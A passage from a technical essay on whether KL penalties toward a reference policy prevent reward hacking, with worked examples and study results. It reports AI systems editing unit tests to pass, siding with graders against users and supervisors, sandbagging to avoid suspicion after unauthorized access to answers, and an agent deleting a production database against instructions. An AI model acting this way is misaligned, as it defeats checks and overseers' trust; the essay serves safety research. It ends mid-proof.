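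Even when a recipe keeps the original reference, the KL penalty may be too weak to matter. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to certainty adds 13.8 nats of divergence. At a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty for this is about 0.014 units of reward, while the reward for a correct answer is typically 1. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. For a pass-or-fail reward, this roughly doubles or more than doubles the gap between passing and failing, so the penalty becomes even weaker relative to the reward.

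### How far such training moves a model

On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A change that large requires a policy to move at least 0.96 nats from its starting point, on average over those problems. The actual distance was probably much greater, because the model also learned to write far longer responses.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives evidence that reinforcement learning keeps a model closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had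 moved less from their starting point and lost much less ability on unrelated tests.

This forgetting is a loss that the proxy doesn't measure, since the reward covers only the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well. In a small image-recognition experiment, a quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the network's weights had changed. In the language-model experiments, KL explained 71%. This KL divergence averages over the original model's responses, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained model's. In the image experiment, the usual direction explained 93%.

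*Retaining by Doing* (2025), a separate test, was less conclusive. It also found that reinforcement learning moved models less and caused less forgetting, but the correlation between KL and forgetting across all its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52. A linear fit with that correlation explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the relationship they found holds for the largest models.

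"RL's Razor" attributes reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training to learning from the model's own responses. Reinforcement learning makes successful responses that the model already gives more likely, whereas supervised answers can pull the model towards an arbitrary, distant distribution. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training on a pass-or-fail reward ends at the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the starting policy conditioned on success, if the network can represent it.

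The closest successful policy can be far from the original model, and it can succeed for the wrong reasons. Suppose a coding model solves a problem properly in 10% of attempts and passes by tampering with the tests in 0.1%. Conditioning on a pass gives a policy 2.3 nats from the model that tampers about 1% of the time. On a harder problem, which the model solves properly in only 0.001% of attempts while tampering at the same rate, the closest successful policy is 6.9 nats away and tampers 99% of the time. Staying as close as possible to the model while always passing doesn't prevent tampering here, because the model already passes more often by tampering than by solving the problem.

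### Reward-seeking at different stages of one run

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied how reward-seeking changes during a long reinforcement learning run. They use the term for how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores its work. They compared four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a run that aimed at capabilities and had no safety training.

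To measure it, they trained copies of each model on invented documents. In one test, they taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught another the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would help it finish a coding task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion (%) | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty (%) |
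|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The late version could be more honest or much less honest than the early one, depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also measured neutral choices of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations. The models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was strong in some evaluations and uncertain in others. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later models had absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found none that accounted for the change, though the evidence comes from a single run.

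This comparison is by stage of training rather than KL divergence, so it doesn't show how much reward-seeking to expect at a given distance. Reward-seeking and KL divergence may not correspond closely. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that tries to please its grader and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The KL divergence between two such models would be zero on those tasks, even if they behaved very differently elsewhere.

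### Do verifiable rewards need less closeness?

Developers have a reasonable argument for dropping the penalty when a program scores answers by comparing them with the known solution. Unlike a learned reward model, the program also works on unfamiliar responses, so the validated distribution is effectively much wider and the policy can move further before the proxy fails. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning for a related reason, having found that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

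The gradient regularization study offers a fairly direct test. It trained models on school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One came from rules that checked the answer, and the other from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that judged correctness and could see the right answer. Both rewards also gave some credit for formatting. The table shows actual accuracy on test problems.

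| Reward | Policy size | Before training (%) | No penalty (%) | KL penalty (%) | Gradient regularization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty reduced accuracy in the smaller model and made little difference in the larger one. With the judge, the larger model did far worse after training without a penalty than it did before training. In such runs, models learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The experimenters did not tune the penalty's strength for these tasks, so a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less with the rule-based reward.

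The rule-based reward had a milder problem on harder mathematics. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth kept improving slightly. The paper calls this a form of reward hacking, but the model was still more accurate on both groups than at the start.

The reply is weaker for agents that can affect the check. Højmark and colleagues tested two models, based on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that the research group Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the reward. Both learned to edit the test files. A unit test can be a good proxy for correct code as long as nobody changes it, and editing it takes the model outside the conditions in which the proxy works.

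This training also increased reward-seeking. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the gpt-oss model, and from 2 to 15 for the Kimi model. The documents used in this measurement never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit tests.

Højmark and colleagues also cite cases involving leading developers' models. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

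A KL penalty towards the original model might have needed a large coefficient, β, to prevent such behaviour. Suppose the original model edits the tests once in 1,000 attempts and never passes otherwise, and that passing earns 1 unit of reward. A policy that always edits the tests is then 6.9 nats from the original model. By the threshold rule, β would have to be above about 0.14 to keep editing in the minority, which is 140 times DeepSeek's coefficient.

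A penalty that strong would also discourage legitimate progress. If the reference instead solved the problem properly once in 1,000 attempts, learning to do so every time would require the same KL divergence of 6.9 nats. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularization a last-resort hedge for a similar reason, since it limits the damage a bad proxy can do without repairing the proxy. For unit tests, the more direct repair is to deny the agent access to the test files.

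## Small action changes with large consequences

A policy can choose its actions almost exactly as the reference does and still do great harm, because many slight changes can add up over a long task, or one rare action can determine the outcome. A small KL budget may therefore fail to rule out what Gao and colleagues call "extremely small but well targeted perturbations". How much harm a budget allows depends largely on whether it applies to each step or to a whole episode (one complete run of the task).

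### A walk of 1,000 steps

Suppose an agent raises or lowers some quantity by one unit at each of 1,000 steps. The quantity could be a valve setting or the number of shares a firm holds. The reference policy moves up with probability 0.50, and the new policy with probability 0.55. The KL divergence at each step is

$$0.55\log\frac{0.55}{0.50} + 0.45\log\frac{0.45}{0.50} \approx 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

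A few steps are not enough to tell the two policies apart. But the new policy ends 100 units above its starting point on average, while the reference policy ends where it started on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The new average endpoint is therefore 3.2 standard deviations higher. If ending at 100 or higher causes some harm, the probability of that harm rises from about 0.09% to about 51%.

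Longer episodes make the problem worse, because the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

| Steps | KL per step (nats) | KL for the episode (nats) | Shift in the average endpoint (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 50 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 500 | 32 |

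### Budgets for a step and for an episode

The third column of the table comes from the chain rule for KL divergence. Let τ be a trajectory, the full record of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ in an episode. Its probability under a policy is

$$P_\pi(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where μ gives the probability of each starting state and $p$ describes how the environment responds. Both policies face the same environment, so μ and $p$ cancel in the probability ratio. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the new policy's trajectories gives

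$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_{\pi_0}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

So the divergence between whole trajectories is the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

By the chain rule, the total divergence also equals the divergence between the final-state distributions plus the average divergence of the rest of the trajectory, given the final state. The second term is never negative, so the final-state distributions can't diverge more than the trajectory distributions do. This is a case of the data processing inequality, and the same argument works for any other fact about the episode, such as whether a disaster happened. A KL budget for the whole episode therefore limits how much the agent can change the distribution of states it reaches, even though the developer measures only its action probabilities.

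In the walk, all routes to a given endpoint are equally likely under both policies, so the endpoint distributions alone differ by the full 5 nats. Mroueh's sub-Gaussian bound then implies that a policy within 5 nats can move the average endpoint by at most about 3.2 standard deviations, a limit the steady tilt nearly reaches.

The effect of a 0.005-nat limit depends greatly on what it applies to. The next table covers two separate cases. The first is the 1,000-step walk, and the second is a harmful act that is available at only one of the 1,000 steps, where the reference takes it one time in a million.

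| What the 0.005-nat limit applies to | Largest shift in the average endpoint (standard deviations) | Highest probability of the harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | 0.1 | 0.09% |
| Each step | 3.2 | 0.09% |
| The average over all steps | 3.2 | 41% |

A limit on the average gives the weakest protection of the three against a decisive act, because a policy can copy the reference at 999 steps and use the entire 5 nats at the remaining one. A limit on each step prevents this, but it protects much less if the harmful act is available at every step. The policy could then take the act with 0.09% probability at each step, which gives a 58% chance of taking it during the episode, compared with 0.1% under the reference.

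### Why action distance gives no general guarantee

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), an earlier version of *Correlated Proxies*, gives the example of a self-driving car on a road beside a cliff. The reference policy drives slowly and stays on the road, while the proxy rewards reaching the destination quickly. A slightly higher chance of one sharp turn barely changes the car's action probabilities, but it can send the car over the edge. A penalty on changes in action probabilities strong enough to prevent this would also prevent most improvements in the car's driving.

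In the later version, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing average action distance can't guarantee an improvement over the reference. The theorem covers every f-divergence, including KL and chi-squared divergence, and any penalty that starts at zero and rises with distance. For each such penalty and each correlation r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy beats the reference on the penalized proxy but has a lower true reward.

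In the part of the environment that matters, the agent usually starts in a good state and can move permanently to a bad one, which the proxy wrongly prefers. At each step, the reference policy makes this move with probability 1 − γ and the new policy with probability 2(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later steps count. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is roughly 100 steps, the chance of moving rises from 1% to 2% per step, and the KL divergence at each step in the good state is about 0.004 nats. At γ = 0.999, the divergence is only about 0.0004 nats, but the true reward falls by almost the same amount because the agent has ten times as many steps in which to move.

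This result is limited in three ways. First, the environment depends on the penalty, so a developer who knows the environment can make the loss as small as desired by strengthening the penalty. Second, the loss in the proof is small, at most a sixth of a standard deviation of the true reward. Third, the theorem concerns divergence averaged over steps. In episodes that start in the good state, the divergence for the whole episode is about 0.19 nats at either discount factor, so a whole-episode budget would not become looser as the horizon grew.

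The earlier version has a more dramatic result. For any average KL divergence above zero, there is an environment in which a policy that close to the reference loses nearly the entire range of possible true reward, while the best policy is very far from the reference. Again, the total divergence is large even when the average is small. If a policy loses 99% of the range, its distribution over trajectories must be at least 3.9 nats from the reference's, by a standard inequality between KL divergence and total variation distance.

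Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend measuring distance between occupancy measures. A car that goes over the cliff takes only one unusual action, but it then stays in a state that the reference policy never reaches. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average true reward per step can't change by more than the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures. A similar bound for action distance has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. The chi-squared bound for correlated proxies uses occupancy measures for the same reason.

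For a chatbot that answers a prompt once, the two kinds of distance are equal because the response is the only action. If each token counts as a separate action, they are still equal when measured by KL divergence, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. An agent that runs programs or browses the web doesn't meet these conditions, because the same action can have different results and different actions can lead to the same state.

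### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of distance in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato-watering environments. They also compared KL and chi-squared penalties on a chatbot. In the insulin simulator, the proxy is the cost of treatment and the true reward is the patient's health. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and the tomato-watering robot can reach a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

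The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the penalty strength that worked best. For occupancy distance, it shows the better of two versions, one based on states alone and one on states and actions together. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
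| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.5 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.62 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | – | – | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action |

Training without a penalty performed far worse than the reference in the four environments where the table allows a comparison. Penalties on action distance prevented most of this loss, but in the pandemic and insulin environments they gave almost no improvement over the reference at any strength. Occupancy penalties improved on the reference in all four environments. In traffic, the two kinds of penalty performed about equally well.

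For the chatbot, the chi-squared and KL penalties had similar median scores, but the chi-squared penalty was more reliable. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred the answers of policies trained with the chi-squared penalty to the reference's answers between 52% and 54% of the time. With the KL penalty, one of the five runs won only 12% of its comparisons.

The experimenters picked the best penalty strengths by looking at the true reward, which a developer couldn't do. They also tested a rule that doesn't need the true reward, which picks the strength at which the distance falls most compared with the next weaker setting. With a KL penalty on state-action occupancy, this rule worked well in traffic (−1.25 thousand) and the pandemic (−11.9), but in the insulin environment it scored −182 thousand, far below the reference policy's −72.6 thousand. With action distance, the rule did even worse in the insulin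 environment (−460 thousand) and also failed in traffic (−55 thousand).

Occupancy distance was also better at detecting reward hacking during training. Laidlaw and colleagues divided their training runs into segments and checked whether segments with reward hacking were further from the reference than segments without it. In the insulin environment, when one segment of each kind was picked at random, the one with reward hacking had the higher occupancy KL 99% of the time and the higher action KL 79% of the time. In the traffic environment, the figures were 100% and 98%.

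Episode length doesn't fully explain these differences. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) lists episodes of 5,760 steps for the insulin simulator, 300 for traffic and 192 for the pandemic. Action penalties failed to help in both the longest and the shortest. But length does matter when interpreting a per-step average. At 0.005 nats per step, the total over an insulin episode is about 29 nats, enough to make a one-in-a-trillion action certain.

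### One rare act

Suppose a policy takes one harmful act with probability $q$, and the act causes harm of size $h$. The expected harm is

$$q \times h$$

A limit on distance can keep the probability $q$ low, but it doesn't affect the harm $h$. If a limit holds the probability to one in 10,000, the expected harm is 10 cents for an act that causes $1,000 of damage and $1 million for one that causes $10 billion. A developer who wants to cap expected harm therefore needs to know how large the harm could be.

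A ratio cap doesn't remove this problem. It limits expected harm to a multiple of the reference policy's expected harm, and a developer can't measure the latter for an act that nobody has seen the reference policy take.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin reported that he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but that it ran a short database command and wiped live records on more than 1,000 executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. Lemkin later recovered the records. The case shows that an agent can destroy a lot of data with a short command. It doesn't show that a small distance from a reference policy led to a large loss, because nobody published a measurement of the distance between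 the agent's behaviour and any such policy. The model the agent started from might have run the same command just as often.

A short command is easy to miss in a per-token average. If a policy always runs a destructive command that the reference runs one time in a million, a 100,000-token coding session is 13.8 nats from the reference but averages only 0.00014 nats per token.

Occupancy distance can have the same weakness. If the act comes at the last of 1,000 steps, it takes up a thousandth of the policy's time, so the KL divergence between the occupancy measures is only 0.014 nats. But the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000, because the policy takes the act a million times as often as the reference does. If the act comes early and the state records that the data are gone, most of the states in the episode are different, so even the KL divergence is large.

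Decisive acts are also harder to catch by monitoring. In the 1,000-step walk, an observer who knew both policies would on average get 5 nats of evidence from one episode, typically shifting the odds by a factor of about 150. If a policy instead deletes a database in one episode out of 1,000 and otherwise copies the reference, the observer's only evidence before the deletion is that it hasn't happened yet, which is very weak evidence.

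### Small changes to a network's parameters

So far, distance has meant a difference in actions or in the states they lead to. A developer could also measure how much training changes the network's parameters. A change can be large by one of these measures and small by another. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes many parameters without changing any output, and two differently worded commands can have the same effect on a computer.

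In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a language model on the narrow task of writing insecure code could make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Most of this effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so it depends partly on what the training data imply about the author's intentions.

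The change to the parameters can be very simple. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, model sizes and training methods, and notes that it occurs with a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter is a small trainable addition to a network whose original parameters stay fixed. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers, a rank-1 adapter has only 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. However, a change with few adjustable numbers can still be large, so a low rank doesn't by itself mean a small parameter distance.

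*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) investigated the cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters. It identified a small set of directions in the model's activations that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data had in common. These directions were present before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment at a rate of up to 45.4%.

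Removing the same directions from the parameter updates had almost no effect, leaving the rate at 26.6%. At least in this model, restricting the updates was much less useful than restricting what happened inside the network as it ran. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave much worse answers to some questions than to others. Narrow training shifted the activations for training prompts and evaluation prompts in moderately to highly similar ways. The paper also tested different training schedules but found no strong example of a run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the reason narrow training has such a broad effect is still contested.

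These models are not examples of great harm at a small action distance. Suppose the original model gave misaligned answers to the evaluation questions one time in 1,000. By the data processing inequality, a model that does so 27.7% of the time has a KL divergence of at least 1.3 nats from the original on those questions. But a KL budget limits change only on the kinds of prompts where the divergence is measured, so a developer who measured it only on coding prompts could miss the prompts where the behaviour changed most.

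### Does capability make harm at a small distance easier?

A more capable policy can change the outcome more at the same KL divergence from the reference. Suppose that only one of the 1,000 steps affects the outcome, and that the reference makes the harmful choice there half the time. A policy that can't identify this step could raise the probability of the harmful choice to 0.55 at every step, which produces the harmful outcome 55% of the time at a divergence of 5 nats. If the policy can identify the step, it can make the harmful outcome certain by changing that step alone, at a divergence of only 0.69 nats.

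The distance also depends on the reference's abilities. A policy that always carries out a plan the reference produces one time in a billion is 20.7 nats from the reference. If a more capable reference produces the plan one time in 1,000, the distance is only 6.9 nats. A model that can already exploit a system therefore needs a smaller shift from its original behavior to do so reliably.

No policy, however capable, can exceed the bounds for its distance. In the 1,000-step walk, the simple tilt already moves the average endpoint nearly as far as is possible within 5 nats, so a more capable policy could move it almost no further. Capability matters most when the bound is loose and ordinary optimization falls well short of it.

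The experimental evidence doesn't settle how much this matters in practice. Gao and colleagues found no sign that their larger policy exploited the proxy sooner, but both of their policies wrote single responses, so neither could search for a decisive step in a long task. The experiment also measured average scores instead of rare harms. A more direct test would give agents of different abilities the same whole-episode budget and compare the worst outcomes they could cause.

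### Measuring or limiting the consequences

Occupancy distance comes closer to the consequences than action distance does, but a penalty on it may not separate good policies from bad ones. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four small grid worlds. They compared three policies: a safe reference, a policy that exploited the proxy, and a good policy trained on the true reward. For a penalty to favour the good policy, it has to be weak enough for that policy to beat the reference and strong enough to make the exploiting policy lose. If the exploiting policy is further from the reference, the penalty strength λ must satisfy

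$$\frac{J_{\text{exploit}} - J_{\text{good}}}{D_{\text{exploit}} - D_{\text{good}}} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{J_{\text{good}} - J_{\text{ref}}}{D_{\text{good}}}$$

where $J$ is a policy's proxy reward and $D$ is its occupancy distance from the reference. If the left side is larger than the right, no suitable strength exists.

The next table shows how often one did, out of ten training runs. The experimenters derived the policies in two ways. The first produces policies that usually take the highest-valued action, and the second produces policies that spread their choices more smoothly over the actions.

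| Environment | Mostly highest-valued action, chi-squared (%) | Mostly highest-valued action, KL (%) | Smoother choices, either distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a box | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Absent supervisor | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Watering tomatoes | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rocks and diamonds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In most of these cases, a penalty that ruled out the exploit also ruled out the good policy. But the test covers only three policies, and another might be both safe and better than the reference. The results also depend on the reference, since a better one would be closer to the good policy.

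Occupancy is also hard to measure in large environments. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* analyses how much data its classifier needs to estimate the distance, but its proof assumes that the classifier can represent the correct probability ratios. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their classifier was accurate in the insulin environment, where they could compare its estimates with the exact values.

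When there is no trusted reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest instead rewarding a policy for being far from one known to exploit the proxy. With distance measured by state-action occupancy, this method achieved a true reward of −1.07 thousand in the traffic environment, better than the reference's −2.28 thousand. In the other three environments, it did much better than the exploiting policy but worse than the reference.

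Two alternatives act on the learning signal instead of the distance. Opryshko and colleagues have the agent check each surprising experience before learning from it. The agent trains one temporary copy with the experience and one without it, then discards the experience if the first copy does worse by the agent's current estimate of reward. Agents trained this way performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in all four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. The method needs some initial data without exploits, and it made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. In the tomato environment, it worked only when the agent had a model of the world that the misleading observations didn't affect.

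Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair the proxy by learning a correction from judges' comparisons of the trained policy's episodes with a reference policy's episodes. In tests with simulated judges, this did better than occupancy penalties when the reference policy was weak. It worked even with a randomly initialized reference, since the reference only has to provide a useful contrast. But in the insulin environment, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse, so the repair had not removed every error that optimization could exploit.

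Impact measures instead penalize side effects directly. Relative reachability, proposed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes the agent for making other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Deleting a database would carry a small penalty if there were a good backup, but a large one if it were the only copy, because no later action could restore the data. Attainable utility preservation, a related method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In a simulation based on Conway's Game of Life, preserving the agent's ability to pursue one randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects.

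These measures work better for single decisive acts than for small ones that add up. In the 1,000-step walk, a move up has no more impact than a move down, so a penalty on the impact of each move wouldn't distinguish a policy that goes up 55% of the time from one that goes up 50% of the time. The measures also require a good model of the consequences of the agent's actions. Unless the designers specify which states matter, deleting a database of medical records might carry a similar penalty to deleting a folder of temporary files.

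The most dependable protection against a decisive act may be to make it impossible or reversible. After the deletion of Lemkin's data, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent with no access to the live database can't delete it, however likely it is to issue the command. Backups help when deletion is still possible. A KL budget of 1 nat allows the probability of a deletion to rise from one in a million to 9.5%, and without backups that deletion could destroy everything. Hourly backups limit the loss to an hour of work, so the expected loss is at most about 6 minutes of work.

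Many useful actions are hard to undo, including sending a message, publishing a document and paying a bill. A developer can require human approval for these, but approval takes time, and someone who checks one action at a time can miss a harmful pattern made up of ordinary steps. For accumulated changes, a limit on the running total works better. In the walk, a rule that stops the quantity from reaching 100 would interfere in about 0.16% of episodes under the reference policy and more than half under the new policy. It would prevent the harm without anyone measuring the distance between the two policies.

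## How far the reference itself can be trusted

A limit on distance only restricts how much more harm a new policy can do than the reference policy, so the fifth premise, that the reference does little harm, needs separate evidence. Developers usually sample the reference's behaviour and look for bad outcomes, or they trust the reference because it imitates people they trust.

### What a clean sample establishes

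Suppose a developer checks $N$ independent responses from the reference and finds no harmful ones. If the reference gives a harmful response with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

which falls below 5% once $pN$ exceeds 3. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/N$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The next table shows how likely harm could become in a policy trained from that reference, under three limits on distance.

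| Harmless responses checked | Upper limit, reference | Ratio cap of 100 | Chi-squared divergence of 1 | KL divergence of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30% | 5.8% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 0.55% | 13% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 11% |

Doubling the number of clean responses halves the upper bound on the probability of a harmful action under a ratio cap, but hardly lowers it under a KL limit of 1 nat. With 100,000 clean responses, the developer would need a KL limit of about 0.011 nats to match the cap's bound of 0.3%. Showing that a harmful action has a probability below one in a million under the reference would take about three million clean responses.

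Actual safety tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model gives harmful output 0.1% of the time, a suite of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding none. If all 2,100 prompts produce no harmful output, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harmful output rate is 0.14%. A ratio cap of 100 would then allow a rate of up to 14%.

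Larger checks are practical when a program can recognize a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports evaluations of a million samples on variations of school mathematics problems. When a model made no mistakes, the upper limit on its failure rate was 0.00053%, at a confidence level above 95%.

Harm is harder to recognize than an arithmetic error. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, note that some harms can be impossible to detect by inspecting the output, such as a vulnerability deliberately hidden in a long program. If a checker misses nine in ten harmful responses, the upper limit rises from $3/N$ to $30/N$.

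### Prompts outside the sample

The rule of three applies only to the mix of prompts that the developer sampled, and small changes in a prompt can matter a great deal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, but 74% produced at least one when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request.

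One study used importance sampling to estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. The researchers altered a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled from that version, and weighted each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method could still miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

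Another model then reworded each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. Asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3-in-10-million chance of answering harmfully. For one rewording, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%, about two million times higher, with no change to the model. A ratio cap of 100 would keep the chance of a harmful answer to the first wording at or below 0.0013%, but it would place no limit on the second, because 100 times 28% is more than 100%.

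Estimates from 30% of these reworded requests predicted the worst risks in the other 70% well, but both groups came from the same collection. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small test sets to deployments too large to test in advance, in the hope that past queries will often resemble future ones.

Checking the reference on a sample of prompts can't reveal how it fails on a new kind of prompt. Suppose one deployment prompt in 10,000 involves a tool that didn't exist when the developer collected the sample, and the reference misuses this tool half the time. The developer wouldn't find the problem even by checking 100,000 older prompts. On the new prompts, a ratio cap of 2 allows the policy to misuse the tool every time, which adds only 0.00007 nats to the KL divergence averaged over all prompts. The proxy may not help either, because nobody has measured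 how well it tracks the true reward on these prompts.

### Close to an imitator, far from the person

Developers may also trust a reference because it learned to imitate trustworthy people. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can be very close to such a reference while being infinitely far from the people the reference imitates.

Suppose a careful engineer never deletes a live database, but a model trained to imitate her does so one time in a million. Her KL divergence from the model is a millionth of a nat. A policy that deletes the database 9.5% of the time has a KL divergence of 1 nat from the model, but an infinite KL divergence from the engineer, because she never deletes it.

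Ordinary training does little to close this gap. It rewards the model for giving high probability to what the engineer did, so assigning a one-in-a-million chance to something she never does barely raises the training loss. By the rule of three, 100,000 recorded decisions without a deletion are also too few to distinguish "never" from "one time in a million".

### The theorem on new situations

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every program that might describe how the person it imitates behaves, and gives each one a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then updates the weights according to how well each program predicts the person's actions, a scheme called Solomonoff induction. The imitator operates in one long episode in which trusted people chose the first actions.

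Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, and let $U$ be the imperfect score that the agent maximizes. For any target below the best achievable expected score, there is a policy that exceeds the target after $E$ happens and satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator}) \le \Delta \ln 2$$

over the rest of the episode. Here Δ is the number of bits needed to describe $E$, the score $U$ and a number that encodes the target, plus a constant for the planning procedure. (Cohen and colleagues divide by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser but still valid bound.)

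The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program that the imitator considers. Write a partner program that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, then searches for a high-scoring plan and follows it.
2. The partner is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
3. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of training data can change their relative weights.
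4. Every program has a partner, so when $E$ happens, the partners together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight.
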